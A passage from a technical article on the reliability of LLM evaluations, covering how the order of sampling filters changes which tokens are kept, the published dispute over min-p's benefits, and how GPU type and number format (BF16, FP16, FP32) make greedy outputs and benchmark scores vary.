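The score for a set of ten templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, even though it averaged 16 attempts at each of 100 problems, or 1,600 answers. More runs would barely reduce that variation. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row because it is calculated as if all 100 problems were independent. Qiu tested only one model, but a paired comparison of two models would remove some of this noise if the same templates were hard for both.

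The effect can be much smaller with other kinds of groups. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, but differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

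An evaluator with very few groups of tasks can't measure this effect from the test itself. Intervals based on redrawing whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time when all 40 tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one. Qiu instead estimated the intraclass correlation from the public results of ten earlier systems and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which restored coverage to between 94% and 95%.

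## How temperature, top-k and top-p interact

In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, decoding settings changed scores about as much as the seed did. Temperature, top-k and top-p interact because each step works on the probabilities produced by the step before it. Papers usually list only the separate values, such as temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, but two inference engines can sample differently with the same values if they apply the steps in a different order.

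### The formulas and a worked example

Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

new probability of token i = p_i^(1/T) / sum of p_j^(1/T) over all tokens j

This changes the gaps between tokens but never their order. The filters then decide which tokens stay. With the tokens numbered from most to least probable:

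- Top-k keeps tokens 1 to k.
- Top-p keeps tokens 1 to m, where m is the smallest number for which p_1 + ... + p_m ≥ p.
- Min-p keeps every token for which p_i ≥ b × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token and b is the min-p setting.

The engine finally divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, the temperature is 2 and top-p is 0.85. If the engine applies the temperature first, it takes the square root of each probability (0.707, 0.500, 0.387, 0.265 and 0.173) and divides by their sum, 2.032. The new probabilities are 0.348, 0.246, 0.191, 0.130 and 0.085. The first three add up to only 0.785, so top-p also keeps the fourth token. If the engine applies top-p first, it keeps only the first three tokens, because their original probabilities add up to 0.90, and the temperature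 then flattens the probabilities of those three.

| Temperature | Temperature first: final probabilities | Filter first: final probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.19, 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.56, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.28, 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.27, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.24 |

When temperature is applied before top-p, top-p keeps two, three or four tokens depending on the temperature, but it always keeps three when it is applied first. Applying temperature first therefore lets top-p keep more tokens if the temperature is above 1 and makes it keep fewer if the temperature is below 1.

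Top-k keeps the same tokens whether it comes before or after temperature, because temperature doesn't change their ranks, and the final probabilities are also the same. The order does matter for min-p, but an evaluator can calculate its effect. After temperature scaling, a token passes a min-p of b if (p_i / p_max)^(1/T) ≥ b, or equivalently if p_i / p_max ≥ b^T. A min-p of 0.1 after a temperature of 2 keeps the same tokens as a min-p of 0.01 before it. In the example, min-p 0.1 keeps four tokens at every temperature if it comes first. If it comes second, it keeps two at temperature 0.5, four at 1 and all five at 2. Top-p has no such conversion, because the tokens it keeps depend on the whole distribution, which differs at every position in the text.

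### Two filters at once

When top-k and top-p are both on, the tokens kept also depend on whether the engine rescales the probabilities between the two steps. In the example at temperature 1, top-k 3 leaves probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.90. Rescaling changes them to 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. A top-p of 0.80 then keeps two tokens, since the first two add up to 0.833. Without rescaling, the first two add up to only 0.75, so top-p keeps all three.

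If top-k leaves tokens with a total probability of M, a top-p of p on the rescaled probabilities works like a top-p of p × M on the original ones. Here the equivalent top-p is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. With a top-p of 0.85, it is 0.765, and three tokens remain either way. Rescaling doesn't change which tokens min-p keeps, because min-p compares each token's probability with the top token's, and both change by the same factor.

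llama.cpp rescales. In *llama sampler*, a copy of its source code, top-k shortens the list of candidates, and the function that computes probabilities divides by the sum over the tokens still on the list.

### Order and defaults in the engines

llama.cpp puts the temperature last. Debian's *llama-server*, a manual page that reproduces the program's own help text, gives the default order as repetition penalties, top-k, top-p, min-p and finally temperature, with a few rarer filters in between. An option called "samplers" changes the order. *Sampling parameters*, the documentation of another local engine, mistral.rs, gives nearly the reverse: temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, and penalties at the end.

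vLLM also applies the temperature before the filters, according to Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, the paper that introduced min-p to the research literature. On Hugging Face transformers the paper contradicts itself. Its main text describes min-p as following the temperature there too, while an appendix reports that transformers applies the temperature after filtering.

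An evaluator can use one prompt to test whether an installed version applies temperature before or after top-p. Nguyen and colleagues give a sentence about rainbows that ends "reflection, and dispersion of", after which the model assigns "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 that falls to 34.4%, and a top-p filter applied afterwards raises it only to 38.2%. An engine that filters first with top-p 0.9 would keep only "light" and return it every time. A few dozen draws of the next token are enough to show which order the engine uses.

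The engines also behave differently when the evaluator omits a setting. According to Hugging Face's *Generation* documentation, transformers uses greedy decoding unless the user turns sampling on. With sampling on, it takes each value from generation_config.json, a settings file that comes with the model, and uses its own defaults for anything missing. The table compares the engines' defaults with settings meant for particular models.

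| Settings | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp server, defaults | 0.80 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hugging Face transformers, sampling on, no model file | 1.0 | 50 | off | not set |
| Recommended for Qwen3 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.95 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B, model file | 0.6 | not given | 0.9 | not given |
| Another model's file | 0.15 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The Qwen3 values come from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026). The Llama values come from *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025), a help page from Together AI, a company that hosts models. The last row comes from *generation config*, a file on Hugging Face.

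For Ollama, a program built around llama.cpp, *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025) lists min-p as off, a repetition penalty of 1.1 and no way to change the sampler order. In llama.cpp itself, the repetition penalty is off by default. The guide gives llama.cpp's default min-p as 0.1, but the program's help text gives 0.05, so the guide's Ollama values are also worth checking against the installed version.

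### When equal settings mean different sampling

Two engines given the same settings and logits sample identically if they apply the steps in the same order, treat rescaling the same way and have no other filters or penalties switched on. If the order differs, they still sample identically at temperature 1 with a single filter, or at any temperature with top-k alone. They also do so at temperature 0, because every filter keeps the top token. A repetition penalty changes the logits, so it can alter the output even at temperature 0.

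At common settings, the order makes a small difference to each token. With the example's probabilities and Qwen3's temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, an engine that applies the temperature first keeps three tokens, while one that filters first keeps four and draws the fourth 2.5% of the time. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens will reach many positions where the two orders keep different tokens. At temperatures well above 1, the two orders can produce completely different text.

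Missing values cause differences that are easier to overlook. Llama 3.3 70B's file sets no top-k, so Transformers applies its default of 50, while Together AI passes no value for settings the file omits. The file in the table's last row lists a temperature of 0.15 but doesn't turn sampling on. Under Hugging Face's documented rules, a plain call would therefore decode greedily and ignore all four numbers, but another engine could read the same file and sample.

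### The claims for min-p

A dispute about min-p shows how hard it is to compare samplers fairly. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p because top-p admits too many unlikely tokens at high temperatures, and argued that it produces better, more varied text. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its main benchmark results come from Mistral 7B, a small open model, with a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.05 or 0.1. Scores are percentages.

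| Temperature | GSM8K, no filter | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, no filter | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

Min-p clearly improves scores at a temperature of 1.5 or 2. The gains on GPQA overstate the benefit, because guessing among the four options scores 25%. Scores near zero mean that the model no longer produced a readable answer. With min-p it could pick a letter again, but there is little sign that it chose better than chance. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than any entry in the table.

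Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern on GSM8K. At temperature 1.5 it scored 48.4% with top-p 0.9 and 75.4% with min-p 0.1, against 84.9% for greedy decoding. The paper reports identical min-p scores for this model and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B at temperatures 1.5, 2 and 3, almost certainly because of a copying error. The error is more likely to be in the 3B row, where the score rises from 73.0% at temperature 1 to 75.4% at 1.5.

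### The human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 70 people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and 54 of them passed the attention checks. The stories came from three samplers at temperatures 1, 2 and 3, with a loose and a strict version of each filter. The researchers concluded that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p, citing a significant paired t-test.

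Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the published ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with no filter. They also found that the t-test pooled all conditions, including one where top-p was only 0.1. That setting is close to greedy decoding, so the three stories were nearly alike and raters gave them about 2 for diversity. Nguyen and colleagues themselves described the strict settings as experimental.

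Schaeffer and colleagues then ran twelve one-sided tests on the loose settings, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on each rating at each temperature. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality at temperature 3, compared with unfiltered sampling. The researchers also sorted the raters' written comments and found that more raters preferred unfiltered sampling than preferred min-p.

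The reanalysis refutes the claim that min-p wins in every setting, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, which would be surprising if it made no difference. These comparisons aren't independent, though, because they share the same raters and the same min-p stories. All 54 raters also saw the same three stories for each condition, as if they were grading a single benchmark run. Their ratings therefore measure how much people disagree about those three stories, and can't show how people would rate another three from the same sampler.

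In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their table and ran a second study with new raters, longer stories, more common filter settings and instructions to penalise incoherent text. They also switched from transformers to vLLM so that temperature would be applied before the filters. This time the differences were large. At temperature 3 with the stricter settings, min-p scored 5.80 for quality and top-p scored 1.23.

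Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's advantage appears only in settings where every sampler performs below its best. At temperature 1, all three samplers had quality scores between 6.7 and 7.6. Much of the disagreement depends on the diversity score for min-p 0.05 at temperature 2. The min-p paper reports 7.80, which would be the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated it from the posted ratings and got 5.80, which is below every diversity score at temperature 1.

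The change of order can't fully explain why the two studies differ. Sampling without a filter at temperature 3 scored about 6.8 for quality in the first study and 1.0 in the second, and the order can't matter when there is no filter. One possible explanation is that the "unfiltered" stories in the first study were in fact filtered, because the transformers library applies a top-k of 50 by default. The new stories and instructions may also have contributed.

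### Tuning one sampler more than another

Schaeffer and colleagues reran the GSM8K benchmark on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, in base and instruction-trained versions. They used 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, six values for each of top-k, top-p and min-p, and three seeds. This experiment and a rerun took about 6,000 hours in total on A100 graphics cards. For each sampler, they averaged the scores across seeds, drew between 1 and 100 combinations of settings at random, and recorded the best score. They repeated the draw 150 times to estimate the score a user could expect after a given amount of tuning.

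Min-p did about as well as the other samplers when all were tuned equally. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the sweep had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. When the sweep was rerun with the standard format, min-p did better than the other samplers for two of twelve models.

The two papers partly address different questions. Nguyen and colleagues fix the temperature, as many users do, and test which filter performs best. Schaeffer and colleagues compare samplers, each at its best temperature. For many models that temperature is low, which leaves filters little to remove. Both results can be true because min-p protects a model from the effects of a high temperature, and so does choosing a lower one. The second comparison is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know how accurate a model can be.

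The best of many noisy results is likely to be inflated by luck, as with temperatures tuned on AIME'24, so a method tried at more settings can appear to win even if it is no better. In the original paper's creative-writing test, where a judge model compared outputs with a fixed baseline, min-p was tried at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as unfiltered sampling. Each win rate had a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points, or a standard error of 1.9. If min-p had 20 settings and unfiltered sampling had 2, all equally good and with independent errors, min-p's best win rate would be about 2.5 points higher than unfiltered sampling's on average. Errors on shared prompts are not fully independent, so the real bias was probably smaller.

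Choosing which result to report can add to this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had reported the score from the better of two settings for min-p (52.0% instead of 50.1%) and from the worse of two for top-p (50.1% instead of 50.4%). The revised version reports the better top-p score.

Its appendix also contains a direct measurement of the noise. In the headline result, min-p 0.1 had a win rate of 56.5% at temperature 1.5, against 53.2% for unfiltered sampling at the same temperature. A second run of the same min-p setting with another seed scored 52.9%, which would have put min-p slightly behind in the main table.

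### How strict filters offset high temperatures

Nguyen and colleagues also tested combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p on Mistral 7B, which few studies have done. The table shows some of their GSM8K scores, in percent. Each score comes from one run and has a standard error of at most about 1.4 points.

| Top-p | Temp. 0.5, top-k 10 | Temp. 0.5, top-k 177 | Temp. 1, top-k 10 | Temp. 1, top-k 177 | Temp. 2, top-k 10 | Temp. 2, top-k 177 |
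|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 30.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Off | 34.6 | 33.3 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

At temperatures up to 1, any difference between a top-k of 10 and a top-k of 177 is too small to establish from one run, whatever the top-p. At temperature 1, turning on top-p at 0.5 roughly doubles the score. Top-k can't replace it, because a top-k of 10 keeps ten tokens even where only one makes sense. At temperature 2, the distribution is flatter, so many more tokens fit within a top-p of 0.5. The top-k limit then removes some of them, which raises the score from 12.1% to 30.4%.

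These figures also bear on the dispute. At temperature 2, min-p scored 6.2% in the paper's main comparison, while top-p 0.5 with top-k 10 scored 30.4%. Top-p and top-k did better with stricter settings, and so did min-p, which reached 30.8% at a setting of 0.3.

The formula for min-p explains how the settings trade off. If the temperature comes first, a min-p of b is equivalent to a min-p of b^T on the original probabilities. Sorting the paper's results for high min-p values by this equivalent puts the scores in order too, apart from a reversal in the top two rows that is well within the noise:

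| Temperature | Min-p | Equivalent on original probabilities | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 35.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 34.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 13.3 |

A model at temperature 3 with a min-p of 0.7 scores about as well as it does with greedy decoding, because the strict min-p filter keeps only tokens at least a third as likely as the top one, which mostly offsets the high temperature.

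### Other experiments on open models

Later work confirms that filters matter most at high temperatures. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) tested top-p, min-p and a new filter on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3-Mini. At temperature 2, accuracy with top-p fell by as much as 73.6%, and the new filter beat min-p by up to 25.6%. *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. For top-k, this can only refer to how evenly the probability is spread over the kept tokens, because temperature doesn't change which tokens are kept. Both papers propose a rival filter, so the lesson about tuning effort applies to them too.

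Variation between runs has received less attention. Nguyen and colleagues ran each cell of their grid once, and Schaeffer and colleagues averaged their three seeds before comparing samplers. *Top-b* (2026), which proposes another new filter, reports variances on GSM8K that correspond to standard deviations of 1.1 points for its own method, 1.9 for top-k and 3.3 for top-p. But at an accuracy of 26%, independent answers to all 1,319 questions would give a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The top-p figure would be possible if the test had no more than about 170 questions, or if something besides the sampling changed between runs. In either case, the new method's lead of 0.7 points over top-p is weak evidence that it is better.

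*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) shows the effect of temperature alone more clearly. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, had to describe tree-shaped expressions in words and then reconstruct them, at eleven temperatures with five seeds each. Accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1, while the standard deviation between seeds stayed below 1.5 points at every temperature. The drop was largest for expressions five levels deep, from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on those with two levels stayed between 53% and 63%. Low variation between runs is no evidence that a temperature suits the model. Mistral 7B scored zero on GSM8K at temperature 2 without a filter, and scores don't vary between runs when a model fails every question.

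No temperature is best for every task. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the tasks they tested, and that alignment training can reduce the variation between samples. That work began in 2024, before long-reasoning models became common. Such models tended to do better at higher temperatures in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter writing model scored higher at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 than at lower ones, and that top-p had less effect than temperature.

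Studies like *Writer-R1* vary one setting while holding the others fixed, which can hide an interaction. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* asked models to draw random values from a given distribution and found them heavily biased at every setting, even at a temperature of 10. But if top-k stayed at Qwen3's recommended 20 throughout, even the highest temperature could spread the probability over only 20 tokens. In that case, the experiment doesn't show whether raising the temperature would remove the bias with the filters off.

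### Redundant settings and recommended ones

In several common combinations, at least one setting has no effect. At temperature 0 or with top-k 1, the other filters are redundant. Mistral 7B's scores barely depended on top-k when top-p was 0.9 or below and temperature was 1 or less. When several filters are on, the strictest one at each position usually determines which tokens can be sampled, and the strictest filter can change from one position to the next.

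The model file with temperature 0.15, top-k 50, top-p 0.75 and min-p 0.06 is an extreme case. At that temperature, the top token in the five-token example rises from 50% to 99% before any filter acts. If temperature comes first, a min-p of 0.06 is equivalent to a min-p of 0.06^0.15, or 0.66, on the original probabilities. Fifty tokens could pass that test only if the top one had a probability of 3% or less, so top-k almost never has any effect. An evaluator who varied top-k for this model and saw no change could not conclude anything about top-k in general.

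A developer's recommended settings are part of the model under test, much like its prompt template. At temperature 1 with no filter, Mistral 7B scored 17.5% on GSM8K, less than half its greedy score. Using the same settings for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because they can suit one model and handicap another. Using each developer's recommended settings avoids this problem, and also avoids the bias of picking the best of many results, though some developers will have tuned their settings more than others. If two models rank differently under common and recommended settings, the evaluator can report both results.

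Copying a model's recommended settings does not always reproduce the intended sampling. If an evaluator enters Qwen3's temperature, top-k and top-p in llama.cpp, the program still applies a min-p of 0.05 and applies temperature last. To match an engine that applies temperature first, the evaluator has to turn min-p off and use the "samplers" option to move temperature to the front.

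## The same model on different hardware and number formats

Even with the same weights, the same prompt and greedy decoding, a model can give different answers on two machines. The graphics card and the number format affect how calculations are rounded, which changes the model's logits.

### Why the order of addition changes a sum

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest hold the fraction, which sets its precision.

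| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Step between neighbouring numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |

BF16 covers about the same range of sizes as FP32, but with much coarser steps. FP16 has steps eight times finer than BF16 but covers a narrower range.

After each addition, the hardware rounds the result to a number the format can hold, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 then rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. FP16 gives 1.0039 in one order and 1.0049 in the other, while FP32 gives the same result in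 both. Such differences are smaller and rarer in FP32, but they still occur. For example, the order of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 changes the last bits of the FP32 result.

Each logit results from a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms. A graphics card splits a long sum into pieces, totals the pieces in parallel and combines the results. The software chooses the split based on the card and the shape of the matrices, so a different card may add the same numbers in a different order.

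In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions that an A100 card executes and found that most operations add in FP32 internally, even when the model runs in BF16. Most of the error enters when an operation rounds its result to 16 bits to store it for the next one. Two values that differ only in the seventh decimal place can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and round to adjacent BF16 values, which are much further apart. The error then grows as it passes through the model's layers.

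This process is usually not random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports identical numbers whenever the GPU model, software, number format, number of GPUs and batch size were the same, even on A100s rented from two different companies. The exceptions were some quantised models, whose code lets parallel threads add to a total in whatever order they finish. An evaluator who repeats a greedy run on one machine may therefore see no variation, even though a different GPU would give different answers.

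### When two tokens are nearly tied

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a small change in the logits to alter a greedy choice. If token A leads, token B overtakes it when:

change in logit B − change in logit A > original logit A − original logit B

Yuan and colleagues show this happening in two BF16 answers to the same question. The texts were identical up to this point:

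| Candidate for the next token | Probability in answer 1 | Probability in answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have". The probabilities are all consistent with the logit of "know" falling by 0.125, with no other logit changing. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, rounding moved the logit of "know" by one step.

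After that token, each run continues from a different text. One output may set up the problem differently, contain a mistake that the other doesn't, or include thousands more tokens of checking. The two outputs rarely match word for word again.

Near-ties are common enough to make this likely in a long answer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about 0.01%, so the share of positions with a gap below a small threshold is roughly proportional to that threshold.

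Switching cards typically changed this gap by about 0.06 in BF16 and by about 0.00002 when the engine calculated in FP32. Only half of such changes favor the second token, so the chance of a flip at one position, f, is half the chance that the gap is smaller than the change. This gives about 0.003 for BF16 and 0.000001 for FP32. Over an answer of L tokens:

chance that the answers diverge = 1 − (1 − f)^L

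| Answer length (tokens) | BF16 | Calculations in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 59% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% |

These are rough values. When Cooper and colleagues made the same estimate with the full distributions, it was typically 1.5 times the measured rate.

The calculation helps explain why reasoning models diverge so often. They write much longer answers than other models, and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely tokens often have similar probabilities. Their arithmetic does not seem to be noisier than that of other models. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in token probabilities across models with 270 million to 12 billion weights, and across three NVIDIA cards and a Huawei Ascend.

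Fu and colleagues also found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, although the logits varied by about the same amount regardless of the probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) × d. A change of 0.125 therefore moves a probability of 50% by 3.1 percentage points, as it did for "know", but moves a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points.

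### Twelve configurations in three formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these flips affect benchmark scores. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two models that answer without long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048. Each model answered questions from AIME'24, MATH500 and three difficulty levels of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

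The researchers ran vLLM with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each format, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, FP32 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, BF16 |
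|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

On the six A100 configurations alone, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16. In FP32 it solved 13 every time.

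The paper's abstract reports the 9.15 points as a variation of "up to 9%", but the figure is a standard deviation, so the highest and lowest scores differed by more than that. It is also about the largest standard deviation that 30 independent questions can produce, and an estimate from twelve scores can easily be a quarter too high.

Twelve scores are also too few to show that FP16 gives more consistent scores than BF16 on AIME, where R1-Distill-Llama-8B's scores varied more in FP16. The token probabilities give clearer evidence, because they varied six to nine times as much in BF16 as in FP16, close to the eightfold difference between the two formats' step sizes.

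Answer lengths varied even more than scores. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the standard deviation of an answer's length across the configurations averaged 9,190 tokens in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16, it averaged 211. A reported reduction in a model's reasoning length could therefore come from a difference between machines.

On MATH500, more than 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32 according to the main text, or 99.6% and 5.8% according to a table in the appendix. Even in FP32, 24% of this model's answers and 30% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's diverged on the hardest programming problems, although accuracy varied by only about half a point.

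The work later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

### Card type, card count and batch size

Yuan and colleagues fixed one of the three hardware factors at a time to separate their effects, and measured how much token probabilities varied across the remaining configurations. Each comparison has 20 cases, one for each pairing of four models with five benchmarks. The counts below are for BF16.

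| Comparison | Cases in which the first varied more |
|---|---|
| A100 against L40S | 20 of 20 |
| Batch size 8 against 32 | 18 of 20 |
| Four cards against two, on L40S | 16 of 20 |
| Four cards against two, on A100 | 7 of 20 |

Card type had a small but consistent effect on how much token probabilities varied, usually around 10%. Using more cards increased this variation on the L40S but reduced it on the A100, so the paper's summary that more cards increase instability holds only for the L40S. Accuracy showed no clear pattern. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points on L40S cards and 5.4 on A100s, even though its token probabilities varied more on the A100s.

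The A100 figure measures how much results on A100s vary with card count and batch size, not how much they differ from results on L40S cards. Similarly, each batch-size figure measures how much results at that batch size vary with card type and count. This may be why Fu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with more variation in larger batches. They kept each test on one card and changed only the other prompts in the batch.

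Cankaya compared the factors more directly, by measuring how much each one changed a model's outputs. Number format and quantisation had the largest effect, followed by the code that computes attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones), then the type of graphics card. Batch size and the number of cards had smaller effects. Cankaya calls this ranking rough.

How the cards share the work also affects reproducibility. Yuan and colleagues used tensor parallelism, which divides each matrix among the cards and so changes how the sums are split. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each card a set of complete layers. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and found no change in the outputs.

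### Sampling with 4, 16 and 64 runs

Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They averaged 4 runs on MATH500 and either 16 or 64 runs on AIME'24 for each of the six A100 configurations. The table gives the standard deviation of the six averages, in points.

| Model | MATH500, 4 runs: BF16 | MATH500, 4 runs: FP32 | AIME'24, 16 runs: BF16 | AIME'24, 16 runs: FP32 | AIME'24, 64 runs: BF16 | AIME'24, 64 runs: FP32 |
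|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

FP32 varied less than BF16 in ten of the twelve comparisons. The authors discuss one of the two exceptions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 64 runs, where FP32 varied about twice as much. They attribute this to the small test and the randomness of sampling. The numbers are compatible with that explanation, because even if both formats were equally variable, two standard deviations estimated from six scores each would differ by a factor of two or more about 15% of the time.

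The six FP32 averages had a standard deviation of 0.74 points, about what six sets of runs with new seeds would produce. Single AIME runs by R1-Distill-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family, had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so averages of 64 runs would have a standard deviation of 5.9/√64, or about 0.74 points.

Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest one way this can happen. With 16 runs in FP32 on two cards, it averaged 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% at the three batch sizes, and it got the same three scores on four cards. Changing the number of cards should also have changed the rounding, so the scores probably differed because the batch size changed which random draws each answer received, which higher precision can't prevent.

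More runs reduced the variation in every format. With 64 runs, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged between 53.4% and 55.6% in all 18 combinations of format and configuration, and no format gave clearly higher scores. Its FP32 greedy score on the same cards was perfectly repeatable but about 11 points lower, at 43.3%. A greedy score can therefore be identical on every machine and still be a poor estimate of the model's performance with sampling.

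### LayerCast

Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs if the evaluator can afford them, and using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 weights take twice the memory of BF16 weights, so the researchers built a cheaper alternative called LayerCast, a modification of vLLM. It treats the linear layers, which multiply the data by large weight matrices and hold most of a model's weights, as follows:

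1. It loads the model in FP32.
2. It converts the linear layers' weights to BF16 for storage.
3. When the model reaches a layer, it makes a temporary FP32 copy of that layer's weights, multiplies in FP32 and moves on to the next layer.

Machines that convert BF16 weights to FP32 all start from the same values and make only tiny rounding errors afterwards, though the conversion does not restore the digits lost in storage. LayerCast and full FP32 both scored 43.3% on AIME in all six A100 configurations. Fewer than 3.4% of LayerCast's MATH500 answers diverged, and it used 34% less memory than FP32.

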